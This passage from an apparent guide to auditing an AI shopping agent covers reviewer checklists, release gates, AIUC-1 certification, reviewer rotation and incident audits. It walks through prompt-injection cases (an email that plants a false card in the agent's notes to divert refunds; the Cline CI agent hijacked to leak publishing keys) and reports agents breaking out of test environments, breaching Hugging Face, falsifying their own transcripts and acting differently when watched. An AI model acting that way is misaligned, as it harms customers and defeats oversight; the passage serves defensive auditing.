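| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) | 12% |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) | 54% |
| The same, plus a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) | 51% |
| The same, plus a 7-item checklist fitted to the change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) | 57% |

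Asking reviewers to look for security flaws raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%, and adding a checklist made almost no further difference. Braz and colleagues write that the instructed groups were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The detection rate was about four and a half times as high. The paper also reports that 61% of reviewers with the short checklist found the MD5 flaw, but 28 of 41 is 68%. That is three more reviewers than in the group without a checklist, a difference that could easily be chance.

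The long checklist included an item for each planted flaw, and the website warned reviewers about items they hadn't answered. More than half of the reviewers using it still missed the log flaw. Some participants read the list only after finishing their review. One participant looked at the item on algorithms and judged MD5 a good choice. An item such as "Does the code use a secure algorithm?" only works for reviewers who already know which algorithms are secure, whereas anyone could follow "Name the algorithm and compare it with the approved list."

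Groups of about 40 are too small to rule out a benefit of roughly 20 percentage points. The experiment also tested only reading, on one short change, whereas a release audit consists mostly of running tests. The experiment couldn't measure one of the main advantages of a checklist, reminding people to examine things outside the code, such as the refund key's permissions. Braz and colleagues cite a more favourable study of an OWASP checklist, in which outside researchers' chance of finding a new flaw was 2.92 times higher when the developers had not followed the list. But teams that complete checklists may also be more careful in other ways.

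So the shop should tell its reviewers plainly to look for security flaws, and use the checklist to decide which tests they run. Giving reviewers a longer list of questions probably won't help.

### When the review takes longer than the development

Anderson of Sigma Prime, the blockchain auditing firm, describes a client that uses language models to write code and ships a release every two weeks. The code keeps a major network in agreement, so errors could be very costly. Sigma Prime would normally plan about four weeks to review what the client produces in two. At that rate, one team would review only three of the six releases shipped in twelve weeks.

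A second team would let the reviewers keep pace, but every release would still wait four weeks, plus the time to fix any flaws. This wait is unavoidable in the traditional cycle because the steps run one after another. Developers freeze the code, reviewers read it and report, developers fix the flaws, and reviewers check the fixes.

Sigma Prime now uses rolling review instead. It first reviews a complete starting version in the usual way. It then reviews changes as developers submit them, grouping pull requests that belong to the same feature. Its engineers discuss problems with the developers as they arise. At the end, it reviews the final version as a whole, and its report applies to that version.

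The final integration check is essential because individually safe changes can be unsafe in combination. For example, one pull request might let the shop's agent save facts from emails in its notes, and another might let the refund tool take a card number from those notes. Each could pass its own review, but together they make the notes attack possible.

Rolling review takes more hours. Reviewers may read a function when it is new, after a change and again before the release, although only the last version matters. Suppose a first reading of the refund code takes two hours, two revisions take an hour each and the final check takes another hour. The total is five hours instead of two, but only the last hour delays the release. Reviewers recover some of the time because they already know the code and the reasons for each change. Anderson doesn't say how much, and calls the approach "not a free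 win".

Freezing the code uses reviewers' hours most efficiently, because they read only code that will ship. A team that releases once a month and needs two days for its audit should freeze. Rolling review makes sense when a freeze for the audit would take up much of the time between releases.

### Whether gates can keep up with coding agents

In *The Agentic SDLC*, a paper published by the insurer GEICO, a different Anderson (2026) makes a broader case against relying on release audits. Anderson argues that security gates, the checks between phases of development, assume people write code at human speed. Coding agents can revise a project hundreds of times a day. Anderson cites a study in which critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after an agent revised code five times without security checks along the way. On this view, most checking has to happen while the agent writes the code.

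Sigma Prime's experience supports the point about speed. The 37.6% figure describes the condition of the code when it reaches the gate, so it is less relevant to whether gates work. An audit of the final version can find a flaw no matter which revision introduced it. But more flaws make the audit longer and the repairs more expensive, which is a good reason to check earlier as well.

Anderson also cites a vendor's figure that developers dismiss 65% of the issues AI tools flag during review, and concludes that such review has "functionally ceased to exist as a security control". The paper also cites a study in which nearly two-thirds of a code scanner's findings were false alarms. The two figures come from different tools, but they suggest many of the dismissals could have been correct.

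Anderson's recommendations are more moderate than the argument about speed. Anderson would keep gates as a safety net and a source of evidence for auditors, and would still have a person authorise each production release. Anderson would drop one-off penetration tests as a gate only where automated attacks run continuously.

This seems right for the shop. If its developers start to use coding agents, they may produce ten times as much code, but the shop's agent won't necessarily gain ten times as many tools, permissions or routes to a refund. The release audit should concentrate on those. The AgentLens results offer some support, since Roo-Code has ten times as much code as Aider but took less time to test. The release audit can probably keep up if pull-request checks have already dealt with the ordinary flaws, but it can't if nobody has looked at the code before.

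### The power to stop a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. According to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*), the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and one on reporting what it had done.

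These tests examined a model, so they cover only part of what an agent audit covers. But they are an example of blocking power, because the company cancelled a major launch after they produced an unwelcome result a few weeks beforehand. The shop can also use comparison with the previous version as a pass condition. Even if it doesn't know what rate of unauthorised actions is acceptable in general, it can refuse a version that takes more of them than the live one.

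In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A company that can block its own product can also choose to release it, and the public usually doesn't hear about either decision. The shop has the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale if the manager who promised the launch date also signs the audit.

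A few rules can reduce this conflict. The team writes down the pass conditions before testing, so nobody can relax them after seeing the results. The head of security can refuse a release without the product manager's consent. Only the company's director can overrule a refusal, and only in a written record that names the flaw and the customers it could affect. A good average can't offset a serious failure, so 79 passes out of 80 aren't enough if the one failure lets strangers collect refunds.

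If the signer has never refused a release, the team should find out why. The releases may all have been sound, the team may have fixed any flaws before sign-off, or everyone may know that the signer will approve any release.

### Box-ticking

Checklists get longer, especially after incidents, and the people who complete them get used to passing. They may copy last month's answers, mark difficult items as not applicable, or accept a document that describes a control as proof that the control works. For example, a written policy requiring approval for refunds above $200 shows that a limit was intended, but confirming that the limit is enforced requires seeing the provider refuse an unapproved $201 request.

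The shop can check for this by having a second person repeat a few randomly chosen tests. Suppose the audit has 30 manual items and someone has wrongly passed six. Repeating three of the 30 gives a 50% chance of including at least one of the six, and repeating five gives a 70% chance. At half an hour each, five repeats take two and a half hours. The first tester shouldn't know in advance which items the second will repeat.

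Once or twice a year, someone outside the audit tests the whole procedure by planting a fault. They remove the refund limit from a release candidate in the test environment and tell only the signer, who makes sure the altered candidate can't ship. If the candidate passes the audit, the team has to find out which test didn't run or failed to detect the missing limit.

A checklist item that never fails can still be useful. The refund limit may hold for years, but the shop will want to know if it stops holding. The shop can automate such a test and save the reviewers' time for items that need judgment. If an item has no test that could fail, the team should rewrite or remove it.

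### When the tested version isn't the one that ships

Even a careful audit applies only to the configuration it tested, and test and live systems tend to differ in predictable ways. The live refund key may have broader permissions than the test key. An administrator may have switched on a feature that was off during the audit. The live agent also has a year of notes that the test agent lacks, possibly including text an attacker planted months ago.

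The manifest from the first step helps with some of this. Just before release, a script compares the live code, prompts, model version, tool descriptions and settings with the approved manifest, and stops the release if anything differs. After launch, the harness keeps checking the hashes of remote tool descriptions. At Level 3, the AISVS draft requires a similar check each time the system loads prompts or policy settings from a remote source. The shop is aiming for Level 2, but this rule is easy enough to adopt anyway.

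A last-minute fix needs a retest like any other. If a developer corrects the prompt an hour after sign-off, the sign-off doesn't cover the corrected version. When a repair is urgent, switching off the refund tool and having people handle refunds for a day may be safer than shipping an untested prompt.

A manifest can't capture differences between the test and live systems in their data or in the permissions that other companies store. The shop can copy a sample of real notes into the test system, with personal details replaced, and compare the live key's permissions with the test key's. It can also run one test on the live system right after release. An employee places a $250 order with a company card, and the payments lead uses the live key to request a $201 refund, which the provider should refuse if the limit works. If the refund goes through, the money returns to the shop, which can withdraw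 the release before a customer finds the flaw.

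## Quarterly review by outside experts who rotate

The staff who run the shop's release audit also chose its tests. If none of them has thought of attacking the agent through its customer notes, the checklist won't cover it, and every release can pass without anyone trying it. Outside reviewers work differently and know other attacks. They can't keep up with every change, which is AWS's objection to quarterly testing, so they should spend their time on what the shop's own checks leave out.

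### What outsiders add

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, describes three functions of outside assessment. It focuses on severe risks from new models, such as help with biological weapons, but the same functions make sense for the shop's agent.

- **Confirmation** checks the organization's own work. Reviewers repeat some of the release tests and ask whether each one measures what it is supposed to. They might notice that the $201 refund test uses a key with narrower permissions than the live one.
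- **Robustness** means testing with methods that the reviewers choose themselves, including attacks. They might try to change a customer's card over three separate conversations, which no stored test does.
- **Supplementation** fills gaps in the staff's expertise. A specialist in payment fraud could list the ways that real thieves abuse refunds, and the shop's developers could turn the list into tests.

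Reviewers should probably spend most of the quarterly review on robustness. The CI system already repeats stored attacks every night, but those attacks don't adapt when they fail, as a human attacker would. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview with AIUC's founders, the host Nathan Labenz describes a paper in which human attackers got past every defence they faced. Reviewers with unlimited time would probably get past the defences of the shop's agent too. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist says in the interview that testing has no neat stopping point, and that when to stop depends on how much assurance people will pay for.

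Reviewers also need to talk to the developers. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily." An hour with the developer who wrote the notes function could save the shop's reviewers a day of reading.

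The agent should not find out who the reviewers are. Krywko reports an experiment by the research lab Transluce in which models tended to answer the same tasks more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but reviewers can avoid them by writing from ordinary customer accounts.

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1, the standard that AIUC launched in 2025, is the clearest quarterly scheme for agents. It combines work on several schedules.

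| Work | How often | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical tests of the agent | At least every three months | AIUC |
| Full audit of the company's controls | Every year | An auditor accredited by AIUC |
| Decision on the certificate | Every year | AIUC |
| Revision of the requirements | Every three months | AIUC, with advice from companies and researchers |

The July 2026 version of the standard, which AIUC attached to its submission to the Financial Stability Board, has six requirements for quarterly outside tests. They cover hostile inputs (such as prompt injection), unauthorized tool calls, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, invented facts, and any other risks the company has listed. The tests of hostile inputs and tool calls matter most to the shop.

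AIUC's example of a tool-call test involves refunds. The company being tested first shows how it restricts the payment tool, what transaction limits it sets and what it records. An outside tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorized actions. This test would probably show that the shop's $200 limit exists only as a sentence in the prompt.

The tracking tool could more easily go unnoticed. AIUC-1 lists monitoring tool definitions for changes after approval as something a company *may* do to restrict its agent, not something it *should* do. An agent could therefore apparently earn the certificate with no defence against the delivery company's new description.

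The requirements change quickly. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, described an earlier version with nine requirements on security and seven on data. The July 2026 version has ten and eight, adding requirements on insecure code written by agents and on leaked passwords or keys. Certificates issued a year apart can therefore cover different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which version applied.

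Resilient Cyber defends the quarterly schedule by arguing that you can learn almost nothing from a test on one date about how an agent will behave six months later. That goes too far for a refund limit enforced in code, but is closer to the truth for behaviour that depends on the model, the prompts and other companies' tools.

Getting the first certificate typically takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first accredited auditor. AIUC compares the company's practices with the standard, helps it close the gaps and tests the agent. The auditor then examines the evidence. Kvist confirmed in the podcast that prices run from five to six figures, depending largely on how much there is to test. AIUC's largest customer needed only a few hours of its engineers' time, while a start-up with two or three employees needed much more help.

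### Cursor's certification

The coding-agent company Cursor earned the certificate in 2026. Moras describes the process from the company's side in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*. Schellman reviewed Cursor's documented controls and checked that the company had implemented them. Evaluators tested the agents in Cursor's code editor and its cloud agents, using what Moras calls "a representative enterprise configuration".

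The tests covered several of Cursor's safeguards together. Customers can write rules that shape the agent's behaviour and hooks that run checks before or after its actions, and Auto-review evaluates risky commands before they run. The evaluators tried to get the agents to write insecure code, run unsafe commands and delete data, among other things. The tests comprised two rounds and several thousand scenarios, and Cursor passed.

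A customer who switches off Auto-review or connects their own MCP server may be running a configuration the evaluators didn't test. The announcement also omits attack success rates and what failed in the first round. Cursor offers the detailed results separately, and a buyer should read them.

Several thousand scenarios can leave fairly few runs for each kind of attack. If evaluators divided 3,000 scenarios evenly among 30 kinds, each kind would get 100 runs. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 runs without a successful attack show only that the average success rate for that kind is probably below 3%. Mindgard, which sells security testing, says in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that many of the more than 5,000 scenarios in AIUC's library are variants of the same technique, so what matters is whether the library fits the agent's own tools and permissions.

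### What the certificate leaves out

Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification chooses which agent, tools and data flows the certificate covers. The shop could have its agent certified with only the order lookup attached, then show the certificate to customers waiting for refunds, even though the certification didn't cover refunds.

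AIUC accepts much of this. Its submission says that a certificate shows conformity with a set of criteria but doesn't guarantee safety, and should never replace an institution's own judgment. AIUC also proposed a definition of "AI agent" to the Financial Stability Board, so it could put one in its own standard.

Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Mindgard found no published procedure for what happens if an agent fails a quarterly test, such as how long the supplier has to fix it or whether buyers hear about the failure. A company that relies on a supplier's certificate can set its own deadline in the contract for the supplier to report a failed test.

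The safety requirements seem to be the weakest part of AIUC-1. Zeltser warns that some of them depend on judgment, so documents alone can satisfy them. Resilient Cyber, which strongly supports AIUC-1, also finds them opaque and subjective. The security tests are easier to interpret because they have observable outcomes, such as whether a refund goes to the wrong card.

### AIUC's conflict of interest, and its reply

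AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for agents that hold them. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies were paid by the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings. In the process Schellman describes, AIUC has a further conflict of interest because it helps a company close its gaps and then tests whether they are closed. Schellman stresses that it doesn't advise the companies it assesses, but companies still choose their own auditors.

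AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the price and availability of cover are directly tied to audit results. In the podcast, Kvist argues that a rating agency like Moody's had only trust at stake, whereas AIUC loses money when insured agents cause losses. His co-founder Rajiv Dattani explains that AIUC designs and sells the policies, established insurers pay the claims, and AIUC's pay depends on the insurers' profit. If losses are large, AIUC earns little or nothing, and the insurers may stop working with it. The interviewer, Labenz, has invested in AIUC but raised the comparison with rating agencies himself.

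This incentive is real, but it covers only part of AIUC's business. AIUC collects its certification fee whether or not losses follow, and if a company buys the certificate without the insurance, a bad audit costs AIUC nothing directly. Mindgard adds that AIUC risks its commission, while an ordinary insurer would risk the full cost of claims. Some harm also never leads to a claim. For example, the shop may never find out that the delivery company's tool is quietly collecting customers' addresses.

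AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes a stronger version, which would require companies that build AI to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then risk their own capital on their assessments. This would remove the first weakness, because no company could get the certificate without buying the policy.

The larger problem for the shop may be that the quarterly tester never changes. A company can switch its annual auditor, since BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the same audit of controls as Schellman. But AIUC runs the quarterly technical tests whoever does the audit. AIUC warns in its own submission that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can lead to "correlated false confidence". A shop that wants rotation has to hire some reviewers itself, whether or not it gets the certificate.

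### How much one reviewer finds

A single reviewer is likely to miss many flaws. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known flaws of three types, including SQL injection, the flaw in the shop's order lookup. None found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

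The participants were web developers and the application had no language model in it, so the shop can't use the experiment to predict how specialist reviewers would do on an agent. The experiment is still a reason not to spend the whole budget on one very senior person. It also suggests that a long list of findings doesn't prove a review was good, and that somebody should confirm each finding before the shop ranks reviewers or plans repairs.

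Several reviewers find more flaws than one does. If each finds a share *p* of the flaws and they miss flaws independently, *n* reviewers together find a share of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 40%, two reviewers find 64% of the flaws and four find 87%.

Reviewers are rarely that independent, because they read the same advisories, use the same tools and find the same flaws easy to spot. Suppose half the flaws are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. One reviewer still finds 40% overall, but extra reviewers add less than they would if all flaws were equally easy to find.

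| Reviewers | Independent | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found | All flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 91% | 19% | 55% |
| 4 | 87% | 99% | 34% | 67% |

Four reviewers with the same habits find nearly all the easy flaws but only about a third of the hard ones. A reviewer who is good at what the others find hard is more useful than another of the same kind. If the shop's earlier reviewers were all experts in web security, the next could be someone who understands payment fraud.

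When Yang and colleagues tested eight AI models as reviewers, 23 flaws escaped all eight. Fewer than one would be expected to do so if the models had missed flaws independently. Two outside firms that rely on similar models may therefore miss many of the same flaws, so the shop should ask what tools each firm uses.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

If two people review the same version separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. For example, they mark the fish they catch in a lake, release them and count the marked fish in the next catch.

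Suppose Ana finds 12 flaws in the shop's agent, Ben finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The calculation has four steps.

1. Ben found 6 of Ana's 12 flaws, so he seems to find about half of what is there.
2. If his 10 findings are half of all the flaws, there are about 20. In general, the estimate is the product of the two totals divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 6.
3. Ana and Ben together found 12 + 10 − 6, or 16 different flaws.
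4. About 4 flaws therefore remain unseen.

The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. A rough 95% range for the total runs from the 16 flaws already found to about 25, so between zero and about nine flaws could remain unfound.

The method also requires Ana and Ben to review the same version, work independently, and be about equally likely to find any given flaw. Their findings have to be real, and somebody has to match them correctly. If Ana reports an unsafe refund tool and Ben reports an overly broad refund key, the shop has to decide whether that is one flaw or two.

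The most dangerous assumption is that all flaws are equally easy to find. If the agent has ten each of the easy and hard flaws described earlier, Ana and Ben would each find about 8, with 5 in common, so the estimate would be 8 × 8 / 5, or about 13. They would have found 11 between them and would conclude that only 2 remain, when 9 do, nearly all of them hard.

False alarms make the estimate too high. If 2 of Ana's 12 findings and 2 of Ben's 10 were false and appeared on only one list, the corrected estimate would be 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13 flaws instead of 20. The estimate would also be too high if Ana read the code while Ben attacked the agent through emails, because they would have few findings in common even if they missed few flaws.

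A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe. Once the shop has removed the false alarms and checked that the reviewers covered the same parts of the system, a high estimate is a good reason to pay for another week of review.

Two reviewers need to examine the same frozen version in the same quarter, because the shop can't compare January's report with April's. By April, developers have fixed the flaws found in January and added new code, so the April reviewer sees a different set of flaws.

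### The costs of changing reviewers

New reviewers bring new habits and have less reason to protect a friendship or an earlier verdict. But they have to learn the system, and each one is another person who knows its weaknesses. They may also not know the system's history. A returning reviewer, for example, may remember that the shop accepted a risk in the notes function only until the summer.

The table compares three ways to staff the review. It assumes two reviewers who each work ten days a quarter. A new reviewer spends three of those days learning the system, and a reviewer returning from the previous quarter spends one. In the staggered version, each reviewer stays for two quarters, and a new reviewer replaces one of the two every quarter.

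| | Same pair all year | Staggered | New pair every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers each quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| People with access during the year | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Days spent learning the system | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Days left to look for flaws | 72 | 64 | 56 |
| Reviewers who remember last quarter | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Staggering looks like the best choice for the shop. It brings in a new reviewer every quarter and loses 8 days a year compared with keeping the same pair, while replacing both reviewers every quarter loses 16. At an assumed $1,500 a day, each of the three options costs $30,000 a quarter. A shop that can afford only one outside reviewer could change reviewers every two quarters, but it would have no overlap and no estimate of missed flaws.

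Financial auditing has used rotation for longer. In the United States, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must hand over after five years, but the firm may stay. The European Union generally makes listed companies change firms after ten years, with some extensions. Studies disagree on whether forcing companies to change firms improves audits, partly because a new firm doesn't know the client well in its first years. Auditing accounts is very different from auditing agents, so this evidence only loosely supports overlap between reviewers.

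Rotating reviewers within the same firm would keep the firm's knowledge of the shop's history, but it may bring few new ideas if everyone there runs the same tests. The shop could hire its two reviewers from different firms, which also makes their findings more independent.

Some of the other drawbacks are easy to reduce. The Frontier Model Forum advises giving assessors only the information they need. The shop can give reviewers test keys, realistic data with the personal details replaced, and accounts that expire on the last day. If a reviewer sees a live credential, the shop replaces it afterwards. To keep the history, the shop can record every finding in a register, along with the test that reproduces the flaw, the repair, and any decision to accept the risk.

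### Two weeks with the shop's reviewers

The Forum suggests giving attackers a list of known weaknesses so that they don't waste time finding them again. But if reviewers all start with the register, they will look in the same places, and the shop can no longer use the overlap in their findings to judge what they missed. Withholding the register for only the first week would keep the overlap useful and still save reviewers time afterward.

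1. **Before the review**, staff freeze a version, create the manifest and set up the test accounts. They don't choose the attacks.
2. **In the first week**, the reviewers work separately. Each talks to the developers, draws the paths from outside text to refunds and customer data, and attacks whichever look weakest. The returning reviewer already knows last quarter's findings, so the two aren't fully independent.
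3. **At the start of the second week**, they compare lists, confirm each finding on the frozen version and estimate how many flaws remain. Last quarter's known findings stay out of the calculation.
4. **They then open the register** and check that old repairs still hold. They also read a random twenty of the sentences in which developers explained why a change didn't need a release audit.
5. **In the last days**, they combine their findings, because one finding from each may together make a longer attack, such as the one through the customer notes.
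6. **The final report** ranks the findings and goes to the company's director as well as the developers. The shop gives each finding an owner and a repair date, and a reviewer retests the serious ones.

Reviewers should be free to report findings the shop dislikes. A reviewer who wants to be invited back next quarter has a reason to go easy on the shop, so the shop can fix the fee in advance, hire reviewers for both quarters at once and let someone other than the agent's product manager choose them.

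### The audits that frontier developers face

Krywko reports that plans to restrain the most powerful AI models increasingly rely on independent audits of the companies that build them. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's law as the first to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

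Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, with the right to publish what they find. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo agrees that auditors who have a desk at the company and drink with its staff will find it hard to criticize people who have become their friends. Rotation would help, but it requires a supply of qualified people, and both Chiodo and the Frontier Model Forum say they are scarce. The shop can find replacements more easily because it needs people who can attack an agent and understand payments, not specialists in biological weapons.

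These audits also differ in scope, since they examine the developer, its internal controls and the dangers of its models, not the tools, data and credentials that another company connects to a model. An auditor at OpenAI or Google could do excellent work without learning that the shop's refund key has no limit. AIUC likewise argued to the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificates and model documentation don't show that a particular use of the model is properly set up.

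An audit of the model's developer can still help the shop's reviewers decide where to start. If it found that the model often follows instructions hidden in documents, they can spend more of the first week on emails and parcel statuses. They should try hidden instructions even if the model resisted them well in the audit, because the harness or the shop's own prompt could undo that resistance.

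## Audits after an incident and the checks they add

Suppose that, a few weeks after a quarterly review found no problems, a customer complains that a $180 refund never arrived. The payment records show that the agent sent it to a card the customer has never owned. Before the last release, staff had run this kind of attack 300 times, and it never succeeded. But those runs used six stored emails that all announced a new card, while this attacker's email posed as a message from the customer's bank. The shop now has to stop the losses, explain this event in detail, and add a check that would catch the same flaw next time.

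### From the complaint to a new check

The audit has eight steps.

1. **Contain the damage.** The shop turns off the refund tool and has people handle refunds. If the refund key may have leaked, staff replace it and confirm that the payment provider refuses the old one.
2. **Preserve logs and versions.** Staff copy the email, the customer notes, the tool log and the release manifest to storage that the agent can't write to. They do this before anyone deletes the false note or restarts the server, since either could destroy evidence.
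3. **Reproduce the attack.** They run the old version with the real email and a stand-in refund tool. If the attack works one time in ten, 29 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.
4. **Find the cause and repair it.** "The model was fooled" is true, but it doesn't tell developers what to change. The attack needed three conditions: the agent copied a claim from an email into its notes, it later treated the note as fact, and the refund tool accepted a card that hadn't paid for the order. Developers can remove each condition in turn and rerun the attack. The third is the best one to repair, because ordinary code can enforce it every time.
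5. **Search for the same flaw elsewhere.** Other tools may also act on what the notes say. The shop also searches its payment records for earlier refunds to the wrong card, which takes one database query and no language model.
6. **Write a check.** A test calls the refund tool directly with a card that didn't pay for the order, and expects a refusal.
7. **Prove the check.** It has to fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one. A check that passes on both detects nothing, and one that fails on both would block every change.
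8. **Place it in the cheapest layer that can run it.** The refund-card test takes seconds, so it goes on every pull request. A check of the live key's permissions needs the release layer. Whether the agent should keep such notes at all is a question for the quarterly reviewers.

In this case, the new check uses fewer resources than the 300 attack runs. It is also more reliable because its result doesn't depend on how the attacker words the email.

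### The Cline compromise

In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorized version of Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the underlying flaw, describes the incident in *Clinejection* (2026). Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives the same main events.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an AI agent to their CI system to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone can post on GitHub. The agent could run commands, so a stranger could hide instructions in an issue and, in a few further steps, get the keys Cline uses to publish new versions. Khan reported this privately on 1 January, tried several more times to contact the company, and disclosed it publicly on 9 February.

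Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong key for npm, the public registry that distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February somebody used the key that still worked to publish an altered version of the tool, and Cline took about eight hours to replace that version. The altered version installed the agent OpenClaw on users' machines without their consent and did nothing else. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low. The intruder could have used the same key to publish something much worse.

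The failed key replacement is the mistake other teams are most likely to repeat. Cline had checked npm's management page, which listed no active keys because it didn't show the exposed one. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they held working Cline keys. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old key, audited every release up to 9 February and found nothing wrong. That audit stopped too early, because the key still worked. Cline later extended it to 17 February, comparing published versions with its source code and CI records, and found only the one unauthorized release.

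A team could derive these four checks from the case.

| Check | Layer | Likely effect at Cline |
|---|---|---|
| A CI job that strangers can trigger gives its model no tool for running commands or changing files | Pull request, as a static check of the CI settings | Blocks the change of 21 December |
| After someone replaces a key, the service that issued it refuses the old one | Release, and immediately after any emergency replacement | Reveals the surviving key on 9 February |
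| Every published version matches an approved CI run | An hourly job in the CI system | Raises an alarm within an hour on 17 February |
| A test report sent to the security address gets a useful reply within two working days | Quarter | Reveals that nobody is acting on reports |

The first check needs more than the usual proof. Cline deleted the faulty job, so the check would pass on the repaired version because there would be nothing left to examine. The team should also run it on a job that only reads issues, which ought to pass. For the second check, staff can query the registry for the account the old key belongs to, without trying to publish with the key.

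The third check only shortens the exposure. Cline has since removed its long-lived npm keys, and each new version carries a signed record of the source code and CI run that produced it. Plate advises users to watch for versions where such a record disappears. For any package the shop uses that normally has one, a pull-request check can block updates without it.

The fourth check would have mattered most, because Khan's report went unaddressed for 39 days. Khan notes that Cline advertised its compliance with SOC 2, a common standard for auditing a company's security controls, but compliance evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone reads incoming security reports.

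### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but, as far as anyone knows, didn't. Khan noticed several between 31 January and 3 February, when Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way. He thought someone had probably tampered with them but couldn't tell whether it was an attacker or another researcher. Investigating those failures might have led Cline to the flaw two weeks before the unauthorized release.

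At the shop, a near miss might be that the agent requests a $900 refund to a stranger's card and the payment provider refuses it because it exceeds the $200 limit. Nobody loses money, but the agent followed the attacker's instructions, and a $150 request would have gone through. The shop should take the near miss through all eight steps.

An organization can't run the full procedure for every suspicious email. A reasonable rule is to count the safeguards that were left to prevent harm. If one or none remained, the event gets the full procedure. If several remained, staff can record the event and investigate only if such events become more frequent.

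In a much larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Warning signs first appeared weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Sabin's *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (2026) dates them to May, when teams saw agents breaking out of their test environments. Warnings look clearer in hindsight, especially at a company that runs tens of thousands of agents. Still, IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes OpenAI's response, and the plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) includes a stronger, centralized process for handling incidents.

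### How large an outside inquiry can get

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Three people wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because the first sets of data were incomplete.

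The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Nobody could read all this in six days, so the investigators had AI agents read it, using roughly $400,000 of model credits from OpenAI. Thirteen of the shop's $30,000 quarterly reviews would cost about the same.

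Even so, the evidence had gaps. METR estimates that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. The transcripts didn't show when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of their own record. The investigators also couldn't rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough inquiry requires being able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour. The shop can avoid some of these problems with little effort by recording the time of every tool call, storing the log where the agent can't reach it, and asking its supplier how long old model versions stay available.

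METR had three doubts about the AI readers. The readers made mistakes, some of which the investigators caught only late, so others may remain. They tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its behaviour look more innocent than it was. They also might have lied, since they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Sabin that the team didn't think the readers had lied but couldn't rule it out.

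Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well models do this kind of reading on transcripts that people had labelled. The best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a test and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities, while falsely flagging 5% of clean transcripts. They conclude that AI readers are useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not for finding every case.

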